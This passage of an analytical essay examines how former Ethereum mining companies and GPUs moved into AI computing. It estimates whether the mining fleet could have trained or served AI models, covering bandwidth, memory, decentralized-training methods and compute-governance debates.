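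Tom's Hardware's *Miner Pivots 38,000 GPUs From Crypto to AI* noted that the expected income from HIVE's switch, about $1 million a year, was tiny compared with the company's other figures. HIVE had just reported an annual loss of $236 million, much of it from the fall in Bitcoin's price and the declining value of HIVE's equipment.

Customers seem to have been harder to find than cards. In October 2023, HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Digital is Now a NVIDIA CSP Partner* announced a gift of 10,000 A40 hours to AI developers and valued it at $10,000. At that rate of $1 an hour, an A40 rented around the clock would earn $24 a day, about twelve times what it could have made from Ethereum in September 2022. HIVE was renting out servers through online marketplaces that match owners with customers, and Bitcoin News reported that 2,600 of its GPUs were being rented out this way in late 2023.

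| Date | HIVE GPUs in computing services | Compared with the 38,000 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 500 | 1.3% |
| Late 2023 | 2,600 | 6.8% |
| January 2024 (planned) | 4,800 | 12.6% |
| June 2026 | About 5,500, including new chips | At most 13% from the old fleet |

The last row comes from HIVE Digital Technologies (2026), which describes a cloud business of about 5,500 GPUs. At least 504 of these are new B200s, and others are H200s, which HIVE also bought after the Merge. At most about 5,000 can be former mining cards, and the real number is probably lower.

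The 504 new B200s make up 9% of HIVE's GPUs but account for about $15 million of the $35 million a year that customers have contracted to pay. Revenue from the marketplaces roughly doubled in a year, so the older cards may still be getting some use. Computing services as a whole brought in $19.5 million in the year to March 2026, compared with $278.3 million from Bitcoin mining.

### Hut 8 and the share of cards fit for AI

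Hut 8, which had bought 1.6 TH/s of GPUs in 2021, also moved into computing services. PC Gamer's *Cryptominers hope they can find a second life* reports that the company had earned about $16.9 million from AI clients through this business. Not all of that should be credited to mining cards, because Hut 8 had bought a conventional data-centre and cloud business from the Canadian company TeraGo in early 2022. Like HIVE, it expanded its Bitcoin mining, and Kiffer and colleagues note that both companies reported major losses after the Merge.

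In the same PC Gamer article, the used GPU retailer BitPro estimated that only 5 to 15% of mining GPUs could be adapted for AI, because only some high-end models were suitable. For 16 million cards, that is between 800,000 and 2.4 million. The number actually used for AI was probably much smaller. HIVE had its own sites and a sales team, but after a year it was using only about 7% of its professional cards for computing services.

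### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the best-known company to go from Ethereum mining to AI. It started in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation and changed its name in December 2019, according to its March 2025 prospectus. It was renting out chips for AI before the Merge, as The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) notes, so it had a business to fall back on when mining ended.

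The Block puts Ethereum mining at 61% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2022, or $9.7 million of $15.8 million. This appears to conflict with the prospectus, which attributes about 41% of that year's revenue to the three largest customers, because the two shares total more than 100%. Both could be right if CoreWeave counted mining pools among its customers. Either way, the mining business was small. At September 2022 rates, about 19,000 RTX 3070 equivalents would have earned $9.7 million in a year.

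By the end of 2024, CoreWeave was running more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres, and its annual revenue had reached $1.9 billion. It had been among the first companies to offer several of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. Its revenue came to at least $7,600 per GPU, about 15 times what an RTX 3070 equivalent would have earned in a year of Ethereum mining. Even if all its old mining cards were still in use, they could have brought in only a small part of that revenue.

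Borrowed money paid for most of the growth. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion in debt backed by its assets. By comparison, Harper had valued all the GPUs mining Ethereum at $7.19 billion. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives annual revenue of $5 billion and more than 850 megawatts of active power at 43 data centres.

### Buildings, power contracts and staff

CoreWeave did reuse mining infrastructure on a large scale, but it belonged to Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner. In June 2024, CoreWeave signed a 12-year contract for 200 megawatts at Core Scientific's sites. By February 2025, the companies had expanded this to about 590 megawatts at six sites, for a total of $10.2 billion according to The Block. At the end of 2024, Core Scientific's sites accounted for more than a third of the 1.3 gigawatts CoreWeave had under contract.

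Those sites can hold more AI computing than the whole Ethereum fleet had. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has about 1,175 H100 equivalents of 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt. At the same density, 590 megawatts would hold about 690,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 for all the cards mining Ethereum just before the Merge.

A mining site can't host AI servers without upgrades, though. HIVE Digital Technologies mines Bitcoin in Paraguay in what the industry calls Tier I buildings, which have little or no backup equipment. It plans its Canadian AI sites to the stricter Tier III standard, under which staff can service any part without shutting the computers down. HIVE placed its first B200s in a data centre belonging to the telephone company Bell Canada instead of one of its own mining sites. It bought new land for its largest AI project, a 320-megawatt centre near Toronto. It is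 also adding high-capacity data lines to its 70-megawatt site in New Brunswick, since mining had needed very little bandwidth.

Staff could move from mining to AI more easily. HIVE's chief executive, Aydin Kilic, says the company's experience with networks, firmware and high-voltage engineering carries over. CoreWeave's three founders were still running the company when it went public in 2025.

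## What the fleet could have done for AI

Each guess was independent, so the cards mining Ethereum never had to communicate or wait for one another's results. If a card went offline, the network lost only that card's guesses. Training an AI model is very different because many chips have to combine their work into a single result. Running copies of a finished model is much closer to mining.

### What mining needed from a connection

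An RTX 3070 mining at 60 MH/s read about 490 gigabytes per second from its memory but sent and received almost no data over the network. Roughly every 13 seconds it received a 32-byte hash of a new block's contents, and it sent back a nonce whenever a guess met the pool's target, which was easier than the network's. If it sent one nonce a minute and every message took 300 bytes, the traffic averaged 28 bytes per second, so a 56 kbit/s telephone modem could have served more than 200 such cards.

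The pool could check a nonce almost instantly by repeating that one guess, so it could pay strangers without trusting them. Training has no equally quick check. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a company that builds decentralized computing networks, points out that different devices often produce slightly different results for the same AI operation. A mismatch between two machines therefore doesn't prove cheating.

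### Ninety days with free communication

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often billions of them. During training, chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change each parameter so that the model predicts the text better, and combine their results into one update. They repeat this step many thousands of times. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training on one token takes about six FLOP per parameter.

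Even data centres use well under half of their chips' peak speed in training. According to Gensyn, the figure was 32 to 36% for OpenAI's GPT-4. At 30% of the fleet's estimated 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, 90 days would have given:

2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.30 × 7.78 million seconds = 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the training compute of GPT-4 and its contemporaries at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the fleet could have done over 20 times as much. This would have been comparable to the largest training runs of 2025 if communication had added no overhead.

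The chips themselves would not have ruled out such a run. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) calculated that 16 million GTX 580s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. The GTX 580 is a gaming card with 3 GB of memory that researchers used for a famous image-recognition model in 2012. By the middle estimate, Ethereum miners had the same number of cards just before the Merge, and their average card was about eight times as fast as a GTX 580.

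But the simulation gave each card a connection to other machines of 1 gigabyte per second, counting both directions, with a delay of 5 microseconds. A home connection with an upload speed of 20 Mbit/s sends data 200 times more slowly, and internet delays are typically tens of milliseconds, thousands of times as long.

### The cost of communication

The simplest way to spread training over many machines is data parallelism. Every machine holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the batch and sends its proposed changes to the others. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, those changes come to 16 GB:

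16 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 20 Mbit/s = 6,400 seconds, or 1 hour 47 minutes

At the 60 Mbit/s that Epoch AI considers typical for home uploads, it would still take 36 minutes.

Pluralis-8B, a model of about this size that a company and outside contributors trained over the internet in 2026, used batches of 8.4 million tokens. At 30% of its peak speed, the Ethereum fleet could have processed one such batch in 7 milliseconds, but the cards would then have needed nearly two hours to upload the results. Over the 60,000 steps used to train Pluralis-8B, uploads alone would have taken 12 years.

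By a common rule of thumb, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP suits a much larger model, with 2 trillion parameters. Each training step would produce 4 terabytes of changes to the model, which would take 19 days to upload at 20 Mbit/s.

### Small memories and narrow links

Most mining cards did not have enough memory to train a full copy of the model. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, because the card stores the parameters, their latest gradients and running averages of past gradients. An 8 GB card can therefore train a model with at most 500 million parameters, and fewer once intermediate results take up memory. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, or sixteen such cards.

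Dividing the model among the cards in a rig would have helped, but the links inside a rig were slow too. Miners usually connected each card by a cable to a single lane of the motherboard's expansion bus, because mining needed so little data. On the third generation of that bus, which was common, one lane carries about 1 GB per second. A full slot for an RTX 3070 carries about 32 GB per second, and the direct links between H100s in one server carry 450 GB per second in each direction. Moving 16 GB takes about 16 seconds over the single lane and 0.04 seconds between H100s. All the cards in a rig also shared one internet connection.

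In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) propose getting around the memory limit by dividing a model into blocks that learn separately, so a machine needs only a few gigabytes to train one block. Their model performed nearly as well as an ordinary one trained on the same text, but the models were tiny and ran on data-centre chips. In their simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived on time. The method might suit 8 GB cards, but these results are far from showing that millions of them could train a large model.

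### Methods that cut communication

Researchers have reduced the traffic between machines since the Merge. One method, DiLoCo, lets each machine take up to 500 steps before the machines combine their results. This cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500, with little loss of quality when the group of machines is small.

The loss grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and it extrapolates to a factor of 6 for 10,000 machines. Extending that trend to the fleet's roughly two million rigs gives a factor of 17, which would reduce 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the equivalent of 2.8 × 10²⁵, near the level of GPT-4. This extrapolation goes far beyond anything researchers have tested, and it assumes that every rig could hold the whole model.

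Machines can also send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose participants combined their work every 30 steps. From each group of 4,096 changes, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. They saved the rest to add to later updates.

4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits uncompressed

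64 × 14 bits = 896 bits compressed, a reduction of 146 times

At that rate, an update for all 72 billion parameters takes about 2 GB, which a home connection could upload in 13 minutes. Downloads are harder because each participant needs everyone else's update.

Lidin and colleagues report pauses of only 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing, with download speeds of up to 500 Mbit/s and upload speeds of up to 110 Mbit/s. These figures don't seem to fit the size of the updates, since uploading 2 GB at 110 Mbit/s takes 143 seconds and downloading 20 updates at 500 Mbit/s takes over ten minutes. They would fit if the speed limits applied to each GPU, so that a participant with eight GPUs had eight times the bandwidth, but that is far more than most homes have.

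In pipeline parallelism, each machine stores only a few of the model's layers and passes its output to the machine with the next layers. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this method for Pluralis-8B. Passing one 4,096-token piece of text between machines would normally mean sending 671 Mbit, which takes 34 seconds on a 20 Mbit/s uplink. They designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token carried the same information as 5,120, which cut the transfer to a third of a second.

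This method is more efficient for larger models. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the arithmetic, so each machine spends more of its time computing. Slow cards also need less bandwidth, because they finish fewer pieces of text per second. That would have helped the mining fleet, but sharing one uplink among six or eight cards would have cancelled much of the benefit.

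Machines holding the same layers still had to keep their copies similar, so for Pluralis-8B they averaged 5% of the parameters every 20 steps, in the background. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a machine might need to send and receive 113 Mbit/s at busy times, even with this compression. In tests, the exchanges failed more often at 50 and 100 Mbit/s than at 200, so the team required a download speed of at least 200 Mbit/s.

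### The largest runs and their hardware

Volunteers have trained small models on ordinary hardware for years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a community that finished a run in 22 days on consumer hardware. The same run would have taken over three months on a single server with eight V100s, so the community's hardware was effectively only as fast as a few such servers. Most of the larger runs used data-centre chips.

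| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Outside participants' hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 112 H100s | Lidin and colleagues, Epoch AI |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | 330 machines over the whole run, 55% of them with gaming cards; about 60 at a time | Avraham and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight B200s | Lidin and colleagues |

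The training compute for Covenant-72B is six times its parameter count times its 1.1 trillion training tokens. At 30% of peak speed and with no time lost to communication, the Ethereum fleet could have done that much arithmetic in about two hours.

Anyone with the hardware could help train Covenant-72B and receive payment through a blockchain. A validator tested participants' updates on small samples to check whether they improved the model. The finished model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre in 2023 on almost twice as much text. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) likened Covenant-72B to a standard model from 2023 or 2024.

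Orion-100B is larger still, with 100 billion parameters, but its training was at an early stage when Cruz reported on it in *Orion-100B* for the company behind the run. The run used single A100s with 80 GB of memory in different places, not gaming PCs, and reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre.

Pluralis-8B is the best test of consumer cards. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. For each unit of available arithmetic, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a group of H100s in one data centre. The trained model's quality stayed close to that of a centrally trained comparison model, but both used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't show how the compression affected quality.

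The contributors' machines were much more powerful than mining rigs. The run required 24 GB of graphics memory and 80 GB of ordinary memory. Of the eight mining cards compared earlier, only the RTX 3090 has 24 GB. Fifty-five percent of the machines had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), and the rest had workstation or data-centre cards. The median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 703 Mbit/s, which suggests that many were servers rather than home PCs.

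Pluralis, the company that ran the project, also supplied much of its computing power. Its 24 machines at the two ends of the pipeline accounted for 30% of the total arithmetic speed. If its other 20 machines were equally fast, the company supplied 56% in total.

Network access was another hurdle. Miners' rigs opened outgoing connections to a pool, which works from behind almost any home router. Machines that exchange data directly have to accept incoming connections. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls and incompatible software among the main obstacles to combining GPUs from different owners.

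### Running finished models

Using a trained model to answer questions is called inference. Each card can hold its own copy of the model and run it without updates from other machines.

The size of the model that fits on a card depends on how many bits each parameter takes. Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers, but rounding the parameters to 4 bits often reduces quality only slightly. A card also needs some memory for the conversation and the display.

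To produce one token, the card has to read practically all of the model's parameters from memory. Dividing its memory bandwidth by the size of the model therefore gives an upper bound on its speed in a single conversation, assuming that it produces one token at a time. For an RTX 3070, with 448 GB/s:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Size | Fits in 8 GB? | Upper bound, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
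| 3 billion parameters | 16 | 6 GB | Yes | 75 |
| 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB | No | – |
| 8 billion | 4 | 4 GB | Yes | 112 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 7 GB | Barely | 64 |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | No, but fits on six cards | 13 |

An English word takes about 1.3 tokens, so 112 tokens per second is about 86 words per second, many times faster than people read. An RX 580 with 8 GB could produce up to 64 tokens per second with the same model. Actual speeds would be lower, especially on old cards that AI software supports poorly.

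The answers would use very little of a home connection. At about four bytes per token, the RTX 3070 would send 450 bytes of text per second, while a 20 Mbit/s uplink can carry 2.5 million. The owner would have to download the 4 GB model once, and the narrow link inside the rig could copy it to the card in about four seconds.

This limit on inference is the same one that governed mining, so the hashrate also gives an estimate for the whole fleet:

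6.6 billion GB per second ÷ 4 GB per token = 1.65 billion tokens per second

The fleet could have generated over a billion words per second with an 8-billion-parameter model if every card held a copy and handled one conversation.

This calculation leaves out data-centre chips' ability to answer many users at once, reading each parameter once for all of them. An 8 GB card can do this for only a few conversations before it runs out of memory. With many users, arithmetic speed matters more, so the fleet's capacity falls from 2 million H100 equivalents, measured by bandwidth, toward 330,000, measured by 16-bit arithmetic.

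Larger models have to run across several cards. BigScience's *Petals*, a project that splits models among volunteers' computers, reports up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B. Each token has to pass through one volunteer's machine after another, so internet delays add up. A rig with six RTX 3070s could hold the whole model at 4 bits per parameter. Each card would send only about 16 kilobytes per token to the next, which even a single-lane link can move in a few hundredths of a millisecond.

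The remaining obstacles are trust and demand. The owner of a card could read the questions users sent or return answers from a cheaper model. There would also have to be enough customers to keep the cards busy. An RTX 3070 could produce at most 9.7 million tokens a day. Even with no idle time, it would have needed to earn about 14 cents per million tokens to match the $1.37 a day it made from Ethereum in September 2022.

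Inference can also contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to update the model. The model can write these attempts on scattered machines. In INTELLECT-2, a training run described by Epoch AI, over 800 machines took part, and writing the attempts used four times as much computing as updating the model. The model had 32 billion parameters, about 16 GB at 4 bits each, so it would have needed at least three 8 GB cards. The benefit is uncertain. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite independent tests in which the INTELLECT-2 model seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, but they caution that the decentralized method may not be the cause.

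### How large such networks could become

Gensyn argues that networks that pay their participants can gather far more computing power than volunteer projects, often "several orders of magnitude greater" than the largest planned training clusters. It cites Bitcoin and Ethereum, and says Ethereum used 70 terawatt-hours a year at its peak, spread over several million GPUs. It compares such networks with clusters of 100,000 H100s, but acknowledges that computing power isn't all interchangeable and that training has needs that mining doesn't.

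The mining fleet's electricity use overstates its capacity for AI. McDonald estimates that the fleet drew 3.3 gigawatts at its peak, or 29 terawatt-hours a year, which is less than half of Gensyn's figure. Even this lower estimate is around 24 times the power of 100,000 H100s, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling. But just before the Merge, the fleet had only 3.3 times the 16-bit arithmetic capacity of those H100s, or 5.3 times by the 8-bit measure. Bitcoin's machines use more power than the fleet did, but they can't run AI models.

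In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest training runs anywhere. Internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year and the largest runs overall 5-fold, so internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Covenant-72B, which appeared three months after the estimate, still falls within the estimated FLOP range.

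Epoch AI and Gensyn agree that better methods can overcome much of the bandwidth problem, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough hardware. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s during the COVID pandemic, and with the roughly $30 billion of equipment in Bitcoin mining. From these comparisons, it concludes that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

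Ethereum is a more useful comparison than either, because its miners were paid and owned chips that could run AI models. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. Just before the Merge, Ethereum had 57 times as many GPUs and about 80 times the total speed. This supports Gensyn's view that payment attracts far more hardware than goodwill does. But miners were paid for work that suited 8 GB cards and slow connections, so the same money would attract much less hardware suitable for training.

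### Computing outside visible data centres

Some proposals for regulating AI rely on governments knowing who has enough chips to train the most capable models. Training over the internet could make that harder. Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, in which one organization uses several data centres, and decentralized training, in which many people contribute computers without a central coordinator. They worry that decentralized training would be difficult to detect or shut down. But they expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt the same methods and have far more chips.

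The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think the fears are overstated for now. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that governments can watch the companies with enough computing for frontier models, because there are only about a dozen, even when each company's data centres are counted together. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, says in the same article that training a frontier model on ordinary computers is almost impossible. The article adds that reinforcement learning could weaken these arguments because it needs less communication.

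The mining record supports Heim and Pilz on training, though it also shows that not all large pools of computing belonged to a dozen companies. Hundreds of thousands of people owned the Ethereum fleet, and no single data centre matched its computing power until years after the Merge. But the fleet's memory and connections were unsuitable for training a frontier model.

Renting the fleet would also have been expensive. Miners earned $20 million a day in September 2022, so matching their income for 90 days would have cost $1.8 billion. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the GPUs used to train GPT-4 cost about $400 million to buy, so anyone with $1.8 billion could have bought a much better cluster than the fleet.

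The record is weak evidence about secret computing, because most miners had no reason to hide. They joined openly for pay, and anyone could follow the total hashrate daily. The fleet also grew slowly, taking about 17 months to quadruple its hashrate during the second boom. China's 2021 ban partly tested concealment. Miners there reportedly resumed work quietly, but nobody knows how many did, and a hidden mining rig needs much less network traffic than a hidden training run.

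Ending payment was also enough to shut down most of Ethereum's mining. When the rewards ended, more than half of the hashrate disappeared immediately, and about three quarters was gone within a month. A training network that depends on pay could shrink just as quickly if its money ran out or a government blocked the payments.

The internet training runs of 2026 were centralized in other ways too. Pluralis-8B relied on a single service to admit new machines, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through one company's online storage. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized, although several developers were aiming for that.

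Inference is harder to control. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's parameters doesn't by itself spread its capabilities widely, because running the model at scale still takes specialized chips, usually in large data centres. The mining fleet is a counterexample for models with around 8 billion parameters, since millions of separately owned cards could each have run a copy. The argument is stronger for the largest models. A trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, which would fill the memory of 63 cards with 8 GB each, or about eight typical rigs.
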